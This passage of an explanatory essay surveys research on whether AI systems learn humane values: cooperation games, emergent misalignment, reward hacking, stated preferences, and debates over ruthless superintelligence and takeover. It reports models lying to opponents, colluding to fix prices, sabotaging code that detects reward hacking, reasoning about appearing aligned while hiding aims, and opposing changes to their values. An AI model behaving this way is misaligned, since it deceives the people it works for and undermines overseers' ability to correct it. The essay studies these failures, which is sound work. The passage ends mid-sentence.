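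The researchers compared this training with two alternatives, using a Qwen model with about seven billion weights. One alternative rewarded each agent for the two players' combined score. The other, Advantage Alignment, is a cheaper relative of LOLA. These are the average points per round:

| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
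| Combined score | Combined score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined score | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Combined score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the combined score did almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents took advantage of them. Advantage Alignment produced agents that mostly cooperated and were much harder to exploit. It does this by changing how strongly training reinforces each action. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, the weight on an action is:

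own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × partner's advantage

A player's advantage is how much better things turned out for it than expected, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1 and sharing lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training strengthens sharing. If they add up to −2, the weight is −7 and training weakens it. The agent therefore learns to be generous when things have gone better than expected and to retaliate when they have gone worse.

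The researchers deliberately trained for this reciprocity. The agents behaved this way in most runs, though two of the eight ended in greedy play. But humane values include concern for those who can't retaliate, and the closest thing to them in these games is a partner who always cooperates. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with such partners in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other two games they partly exploited them, and in one that allowed no messages they earned 134 points to the partner's 102.7. A commenter on niceness in AI systems gave a reason to expect such behaviour, arguing that many different goals favour niceness between agents of similar strength, but far fewer do when one is much stronger.

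Rewarding the combined score comes closer to rewarding kindness, because each agent's reward includes its partner's gain. But each agent could still be sharing only for its own reward, like the food-sharing agent. To find out, researchers would have to test what the agents did when a partner's gain no longer added to their own reward.

Piche and colleagues also trained an agent to play against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that did not learn during the games. They rewarded the agent only for winning coins, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model. When the agent held scissors and its opponent held rock, it sometimes lied, claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model went along with this.

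### Language models in public-goods games

Most other recent experiments test finished models without training them on the games. They often use the public-goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared fund that grows and is then divided equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used groups of four and doubled the contributions. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so a player earns the most by keeping everything, but everyone does better if all contribute.

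OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers had it work through 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33% of trials. They then compared ordinary models from four companies with versions designed to reason before answering. They also ran the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another who has no say:

| Models (ordinary, then reasoning) | Contributed to the public good | Share given in the dictator game |
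|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash, Thinking | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The reasoning version contributed less in every model family, though the difference was small for Claude. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o became less generous as the rounds went on.

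Judged as behaviour, the dictator game results are the most encouraging of these, because the recipient is powerless and even the reasoning models gave away more than a quarter on average. But the points are worth nothing to a language model, so it gives up nothing by sharing them. A model may split the points equally because fair people in its training data do so, or keep them because the game looks like an economics exam. The reasoning steps, which GPT-4o wrote itself, may also have pushed it towards selfishness, since one set ended with a step about ensuring self-interest.

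Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer version with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose whether to join a group that let its members reward and punish one another. The researchers did not suggest a goal to the agents. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. It often gave almost nothing, and groups of o1-mini agents eventually stopped contributing.

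More reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation, however. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. To enforce cooperation, every language model used rewards more often than punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

The agents produced explanations for their choices, but these don't establish what caused the choices. In one example, Llama, the most generous model, produced a partly selfish justification: a full contribution would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and might earn Llama rewards from others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating any of this behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning.

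By 2026, the contrast between ordinary and reasoning models had become less clear. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games that each pair or group played once. The five more recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though it usually free-rode in the public-goods game. But the researchers had told every model to maximize its own points, so the defections may show only that the models followed instructions.

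They then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. The figures below show how far each change moved the average score from what players get if all defect (0%) to what they get if all cooperate (100%):

| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no changes | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Same partners for repeated rounds | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
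| Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

The models' stated reasons for most of their decisions included self-interest. When they could see new partners' records, they even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues designed the rules to work for completely selfish players, so the rules' success is good news for anyone managing many AI agents, but it doesn't make the agents kind.

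Cooperation can also fail among agents that aren't selfish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a simulation in which most groups of language-model agents fail to preserve a shared renewable resource, such as fish in a lake. The paper also cites work showing that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would give up nothing by doing so. Agents that wanted the best for everyone could still take too many fish if they misjudged how quickly the stock recovers.

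### Contributions that help nobody

Researchers can learn more about motive by changing who benefits from a contribution. Huynh, Pham and colleagues did this with five recent models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they may put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, which they don't get back. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

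At a risk of zero there is no disaster to prevent, so contributing costs the giver and helps no one. Four of the five models contributed anyway. The researchers then replaced phrases such as the instruction that the group "must" reach its target with neutral wording, and in a further version added that only the player's own payoff mattered. Here are the average total contributions per player when the risk was zero:

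| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may simply fall back on an even split of the target, which is exactly 20 units per player. A model that contributes about 20 units when nobody needs them may also just be splitting the target evenly when people do need them.

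The results at low risk support the same conclusion. If the risk is 10% and nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 0.9 × 40 = 36 units. If everyone contributes a fair share, each keeps 20. A player who wanted the others to end up with as much as possible would therefore want nobody to contribute. Four of the models contributed about 20 units each, as they did at high risk. Extreme caution could explain this, since a disaster leaves players with nothing. But when the researchers asked in separate calls which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and they still contributed about the same amount at every positive risk.

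Some models also kept contributing after the outcome was settled. When five scripted partners never contributed, Qwen3-235B put in an average of 12.1 more units after the target had become impossible to reach. Some wasted contributions in the study may be arithmetic mistakes, because the models had to calculate the size of the pool themselves.

When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk. A player with lasting concern for the others could have done the same, because contributions helped nobody when there was no risk. At a 10% risk, with the same instruction, both models still contributed about 20 units. A model might also play a selfish character in a game when asked and still refuse to harm a real person.

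## Do AI systems trained on human text and then on reward have humane values?

Developers first train a language model to predict what all sorts of people write, which is why it can play a selfish trader in one conversation and a patient nurse in the next. They then train it towards a character of their choosing. Human evolution had no comparable first stage, since no animal was born knowing stories about compassion and cruelty. If a model acquires concern for others by learning from human writing, it might turn out humane for a reason that has no counterpart in natural selection.

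### Learning to predict people

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict each word in an enormous collection of text from the words before it. The loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose a story reads "The boy fell into the river and his teacher", and the next word is "jumped". A model that gave "jumped" a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9, while one that gave it 30% has a loss of 1.2. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, and over billions of adjustments the model gets better at predicting what both brave and cowardly teachers do when a pupil is drowning.

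*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model that had been through only this stage. In the model's story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. David protects his own ambitions by giving her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what both people want and believe. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

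A model trained only on human text has learned about kindness but is not itself kind, and it will continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's. Developers can already turn it into a rough assistant by showing it sample conversations. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues showed a model fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, which made another helpful answer the most probable continuation.

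In the second stage, post-training, developers use imitation and reward to make good answers likely without any samples.

### The hope of inheriting a decent character

According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines one of the characters the network can already simulate. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and think its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They don't claim to have invented the idea, which several other researchers had proposed earlier.

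This suggests a hopeful answer to the problem of the food-sharing agent, whose good record fitted several goals. That agent had no reason to connect sharing under observation with sharing alone, but human writing often connects one kind of good conduct with another. Someone who patiently helps a stranger with a tax form will probably also refuse to poison a reservoir, and a network that has learned this might extend good conduct to situations its trainers never tested. Reusing a decent character is also an easy way to fit the training data. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution's reuse of the same forelimb bones in arms, wings and flippers.

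Several observations support the account. Claude models sometimes write of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and one running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either statement. In 2025, Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in networks' internal activity that corresponds to being an assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

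But a humanlike character need not be humane. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing its secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. It had presumably learned this from stories about AI, since nothing in its post-training seems likely to have encouraged it. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profits in a simulated business, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, as many human businesspeople have done. Marks and colleagues warn that a character that believes people have mistreated it might resent them and sabotage its developer, because a mistreated person in a story might do that.

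They are also unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. At one extreme, the network runs characters as a computer runs programs and has no aims of its own. At the other, something alien behind the character acts kindly only while this serves its purposes. In one intermediate case, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. Each character could be sincerely friendly while the system as a whole pursued engagement, which none of the characters wanted.

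One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for the solution to a dice problem if it lands heads or a script for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variations, the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's dislike of mass poisoning had evidently spread to what the model wrote as the user. This is encouraging for that particular dislike, but it also means researchers can't assume that the network is a neutral simulator of the Assistant.

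### How a narrow lesson can change a model's conduct

If training selects a character, rewarding one bad habit could select a bad character. Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect like this in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 requests for code and answers with security holes that the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

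When they fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a security class, the malicious answers largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) highlights this comparison because the code is nearly identical in both cases and only the apparent intention differs.

Bayes' rule shows how the persona account explains both results. Suppose the network starts with some probability that the Assistant is each of three characters, and then trains on examples in which the Assistant slips a security hole into ordinary code:

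| Character | Probability before | Chance of slipping in a hole | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 1% | 22% | 1% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | 39% | 20% |
| Malicious | 2% | 80% | 39% | 80% |

Two examples are enough to make malice the leading explanation, and a malicious programmer probably behaves badly outside programming too. If the user had asked for the hole, all three characters would have written it, so the probabilities would not have changed. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as this kind of updating is somewhat too strong, but the calculation correctly illustrates why intention matters.

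In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for these characters inside the networks. They first showed that the effect was general by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

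The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so it contained no villainous writing for the model to imitate. In some of its written reasoning, the model mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

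Later work supports the view that the bad character was there before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small part of a network's internal activity shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training. When the researchers removed this part throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model without the fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.

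Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether stories about villains can make a model misaligned. They searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written stories didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Apparently, practising answering as a villain affects a model's alignment more than learning about villains does.

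Wang and colleagues found that good conduct was easy to restore. After they trained their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to the original fault. Causing the misalignment also took a good deal of bad data. Models became misaligned when a quarter of the health advice in their training data was wrong, but with code, three-quarters of the examples had to be insecure.

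These findings are encouraging for developers who want to repair a model, but less so for anyone who hopes that its kindness is firmly established. A humane person who took a job writing sloppy software would not normally start recommending bank robbery, nor would a cruel person reform after seeing 120 pieces of good code. Training seems to have brought out a kind character in these models while leaving other characters available.

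A model's description of its own character may be wrong. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned AI systems despite behaving harmfully.

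### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The experiments with insecure code and bad advice used deliberately flawed data. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which can happen by accident. A coding model earns reward by passing tests, and sometimes it can pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program report success before the tests have run.

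Researchers gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

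The researchers gave the model ordinary safety training, rewarding it for good answers in chat-style conversations. Its answers there improved, but it continued to misbehave in tasks where it worked more independently. A developer who tested it only by chatting with it would have wrongly concluded that it was kind.

Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last of these, called inoculation prompting, reduced the other misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time it could. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. However, in a separate study of the method, researchers at Anthropic found that more passes through the training data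 sometimes weakened its effect.

Wang and colleagues had obtained a milder result a few months earlier. Their models also learned to cheat on real coding problems, but scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, which covered malicious intent and encouragement of crime or unethical acts. However, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight on other tests, and the toxic-persona feature became more active.

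A model that sabotages a check on its work has gone beyond what its users authorized, but this doesn't establish that it wishes anyone harm. It could be seeking the reward, acting as it predicts a cheat would act, or pursuing its task without regard for the rules. Staying within instructions doesn't establish goodwill either, because the model may have no use for anything outside them. Respect for limits matters a great deal to anyone who uses an AI system, but, like obedience, it is a separate trait from caring about people.

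### Do models have values of their own?

Some researchers have tried to measure a model's values more directly by offering it choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these and asked which outcome they would prefer. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, the researchers gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

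P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the number in brackets. If x's average is one unit above y's and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A model with no real preferences, or with circular preferences like those of the animal that kept trading figs for nuts, would not fit such a formula well.

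Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When answering open questions in their own words, the largest models picked the option they rated highest more than 60% of the time, more often than smaller models did.

The models' preferences were less reassuring. The researchers fitted the curve a ln N + b to the value a model placed on saving N people from a country, then calculated how many people from one country the model would trade for one from another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. If a is the same for both countries, b is larger for Japan by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. The model might deny this bias if asked directly, so the researchers could detect it only by combining many choices. GPT-4o also valued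 its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

More encouragingly, larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power over others, though there were exceptions. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, which would protect a bias towards one nationality just as it would protect kindness.

All these are answers to questions about imaginary events. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such preferences make a model do anything. They repeated the choice experiment with seven models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of choices that the researchers had held back. They then had each model write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, which was either high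 or low in that model's own ranking. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing what was at stake:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better essays when someone urged them to, but they did not write detectably better when an outcome they had ranked highly was at stake. Most of these outcomes involved saving the lives of people or animals, and the models' essays were no better than when nothing was at stake, whereas a person who cared about saving lives would surely have worked harder on the essay.

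The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case their indifference would be reasonable. Still, the result weakens both worrying and reassuring conclusions drawn from stated preferences. It gives less reason to see the preference for Japanese lives over American ones as a dangerous goal, or the dislike of coercive power as a dependable virtue. The exception is in the last row of the table, where the models did worse work for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. Perhaps deliberate training against harm affects a model's conduct in a way that its incidental preferences don't.

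*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and made them perform the tasks they chose, which made their choices slightly more consequential. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. As a kind person might well do, they favoured questions where a good answer could help a lot, avoided those with a high risk of harm, and leaned towards people who sounded distressed.

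But they also strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was about 310 Elo points, which means that between two otherwise similar questions, the model picks the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14). A doctor who was friendly to every patient but found reasons not to see the ones with bad test results would not seem humane. The pattern fits an agent that seeks approval better than one that cares how people fare, although the models disagreed moderately about which questions belonged in this category.

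Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also found preferences that have no obvious source in training. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Nobody rewarded them for avoiding dull work, and developers often reward the opposite. If post-training can leave models with unintended preferences about tedious tasks, it could also leave them with unintended preferences about people.

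### Byrnes's argument from imitation and search

So far, the evidence comes from systems that owe much of their ability to human writing. Byrnes thinks that this is why they are as decent as they are, and that it can't last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post from February 2026, he makes an argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that invents new sciences or runs innovative companies for years can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
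2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know what to do, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.
3. An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates are not.
4. An AI that searches for outcomes is ruthless by default.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, and superintelligence requires exactly that.
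6. So a superintelligence has to rely on search, and it will be ruthless unless somebody finds out how to prevent it.

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps the AI reach its goals, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an AI has the task of cheering up a lonely man. It could help him make friends, which has a 70% chance of working, or secretly drug him, which has a 99% chance. An AI that imitates people will help him make friends, because people in its training data hardly ever drug someone for being lonely. An AI that searches for the action most likely to make him happy will choose the drug. If its designers forbid drugs, it will look for the next-best method they failed to forbid. Byrnes adds that training an agent not to lie can similarly teach it not to get caught lying.

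He points out that researchers who worked with reinforcement learning before language models became dominant know this behaviour well. He also admits that people search for outcomes and mostly aren't ruthless, which he credits to the social instincts evolution gave them. He believes no one yet knows how to build anything similar into an AI.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on whether language models will become superintelligent. If they continue to rely mainly on imitation, he expects somebody to build a superintelligence by another method. If developers modify them until they can go far beyond human knowledge, he thinks those changes will have turned the models into searchers. He considers the first scenario more likely.

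Readers questioned the claim that imitation and reward are the only two possibilities. Byrnes replied that they are the only methods anyone has found that could work, and that many people would be working on another plausible route to superintelligence if there were one. His reply is a reasonable guide to current research, but it doesn't prove that no other route exists. It also leaves room for mixtures, and today's models already combine the two.

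It is uncertain how much each stage of training contributes. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from pre-training. A commenter objected that developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, so older evidence for this might soon be out of date. Marks and colleagues cite research on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pre-training data. In another, small models seemed to become skilled at difficult chess puzzles through fine-tuning alone. Marks and colleagues also note that developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but their impression is that the persona account did not become worse at predicting how assistants behave.

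### Would a humanlike base keep its goals?

The most natural objection to Byrnes is that developers start with a model trained on human text and then reward it for results, so it might search for solutions as people do. A good scientist pursues a discovery for years and tries many approaches, but it doesn't occur to her to poison a competitor. If a model can imitate such people's restraint as well as their persistence, reward training could make it more effective without making it ruthless.

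OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini give this objection some support. The researchers trained the model using only reward, and it took on a recognizable human persona, an edgy rule-breaker, rather than an incomprehensible aim. At the amounts of reward training in that study, the human text clearly still shaped the result. But rewarding the wrong thing brought out a humanlike villain, and MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that ordinary coding tests can reward the wrong thing without anybody noticing.

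Byrnes answers that the objection may hold for a while but not indefinitely. He asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, mathematics and industry without outside training data, so a superintelligence should be able to make comparable progress in the box. He thinks language models as we know them would fail. To succeed, they would have to keep changing their weights to store their discoveries, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if the models kept whatever seemed right to them. If they instead kept whatever worked, they would be training themselves on results, and the influence of human writing would gradually fade.

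Suppose each century in the box adds a tenth as much training as the model originally had on human text. After ten centuries, human text makes up half of all its training, and after 90 centuries, a tenth.

One commenter proposed preventing this by continuing to train the models' character. If a tenth of each century's training were about good character, that share would not shrink however long the box stayed shut. The commenter also argued that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, and that this often strengthens those values. A model could likewise check each change to itself against its existing character. The commenter thought it more likely than not that such methods would keep AI systems of roughly human ability nice, but was less sure about superintelligence.

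Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working. Developers can now train a model to follow a written description of an honest assistant because, in human writing, people who sincerely describe themselves as honest usually are. A model that has drifted far from human writing might no longer connect the description with honest behavior. Developers could use a separate, unchanging AI judge to reward good character, but he expects a powerful model to learn to fool the judge.

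Shares of training data can't settle this dispute, because they don't measure influence on an agent's goals. A small amount of character training might be enough if nothing else in training concerned how to treat people, but it might achieve little if the model kept getting better results by ignoring it. The evidence from 2025 fits both possibilities. Training on 120 good examples repaired one misaligned model, but in Anthropic's study, safety training improved another model's behavior only in conversation and not when it was carrying out tasks.

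Human history is also a less straightforward precedent than the sealed box suggests. People made discoveries for thousands of years without losing their capacity for sympathy, partly because every child is born with much the same social drives as its ancestors, whatever science it goes on to learn. A model doesn't start over in this way if developers keep updating the same weights. They could instead train each new model on human writing before teaching it what earlier models had discovered. But the more of that knowledge came from machines searching for whatever worked, the smaller the share of the new model's training that would come from people.

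## How humane would a powerful agent need to be?

Even if human writing gradually loses its influence on an AI system's goals, the system might keep a little concern for people. Whether that concern would protect them depends on how much the system could gain by harming them. Someone who mildly dislikes killing spiders will carry one outdoors if it takes ten seconds, but not if it takes all afternoon. A powerful agent could be more humane than natural selection, which involves no concern at all, and still harm people to avoid a slight inconvenience.

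### The price of a little sunlight

In the 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why a superintelligence indifferent to people would probably kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would freeze. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

Some people answer that the solar system is huge, so a superintelligence could easily leave Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky considers what this would cost. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, Earth's disc has an area of πR², while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts this share of the light:

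πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (6,370 km / 300,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares that output to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH. The same share of his fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't miss it, but he won't send it to a stranger just because he can afford to.

The $77 figure assumes that the gap in the collectors follows Earth around the Sun. If the collectors instead left a fixed ring open along Earth's whole orbit, about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light would escape, equivalent to about $7 million for Arnault.

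Trade might not save people either. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this holds only if both countries go on existing. A superintelligence might gain more by taking the sunlight people depend on than by paying them for their work. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

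The comparison with Arnault refutes only the claim that an agent will spare people because it has plenty. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, so the example doesn't show what an agent with some kindness would do. In 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million, more than two million times $77, to rebuild Notre-Dame. Rich agents can be very generous to the things they care about, but this doesn't help a stranger who asks for $77. A superintelligence with some kindness might likewise devote a great deal of resources to something other than keeping people alive.

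### Christiano's case for a tiny amount of kindness

In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI might well have enough kindness to spare people. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping existing weak agents get what they want. A very slightly kind agent would make no real sacrifice for people, but it might make a trivial effort.

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. Even a faint preference for letting people live could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend much more than that to preserve the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

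A trillionth of the Sun's output would not light the whole Earth, but it would still be a lot of energy for eight billion people:

| Share of the Sun's output | Power | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10¹⁵ | 0.8 terawatts | what eight billion human bodies use, at 100 watts each |
| 5 in 10¹⁴ | 20 terawatts | all the energy people use now |
| 1 in 10¹² | 380 terawatts | 19 times what people use now |
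| 4.5 in 10¹⁰ | 174,000 terawatts | all the sunlight that reaches Earth |

With any of the smaller amounts, people would probably have to live in artificial habitats.

Christiano has several reasons to expect this much kindness. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weak agents. Anyone who is confident that AI systems will spend less than a trillionth is predicting that they will be at least a million times less kind than people. Selection hardly acts against such small amounts of kindness, because they use almost no resources. An AI with a messy collection of drives also has many chances for one of them to be kind. If it had 1,000 drives, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63%. Drives that come from the same training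 won't be fully independent, though, so the real chance could be lower.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human evolution and history that helped make people kind, and thinks AI systems are very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the list, because if so many different things can produce some kindness, other minds will probably have a few of their own. Who is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten possible causes, each independently present in half of all minds. Then 1,023 minds in 1,024 will be slightly kind if any one cause is enough, but only 1 in 1,024 will be if all ten are necessary. It seems more plausible that one or two causes would be enough for slight kindness, but nobody knows how often such causes arise in machines.

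Christiano accepts one argument on the other side. Evolution mostly shaped human ancestors before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter. He expects kindness to disappear if training includes enough situations where it is a serious handicap.

He also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, because slight kindness may not matter much in a conflict. Suppose two AI systems are fighting for control of everything, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51% by building factories so fast that they ruin Earth's climate. To that system, the extra percentage point is worth ten billion times as much as a trillionth of the prize. Weaker AI systems might also kill people to carry out threats, or because they had no safer way to stop people from fighting back. Soares doesn't expect long fights, because he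 thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Another commenter first put the chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to about 20%.

### Soares's reply: kind to whom, and how?

Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks that an agent can "care about the preferences of weak agents" in a great many ways, and that most of them would be no use to us. For example:

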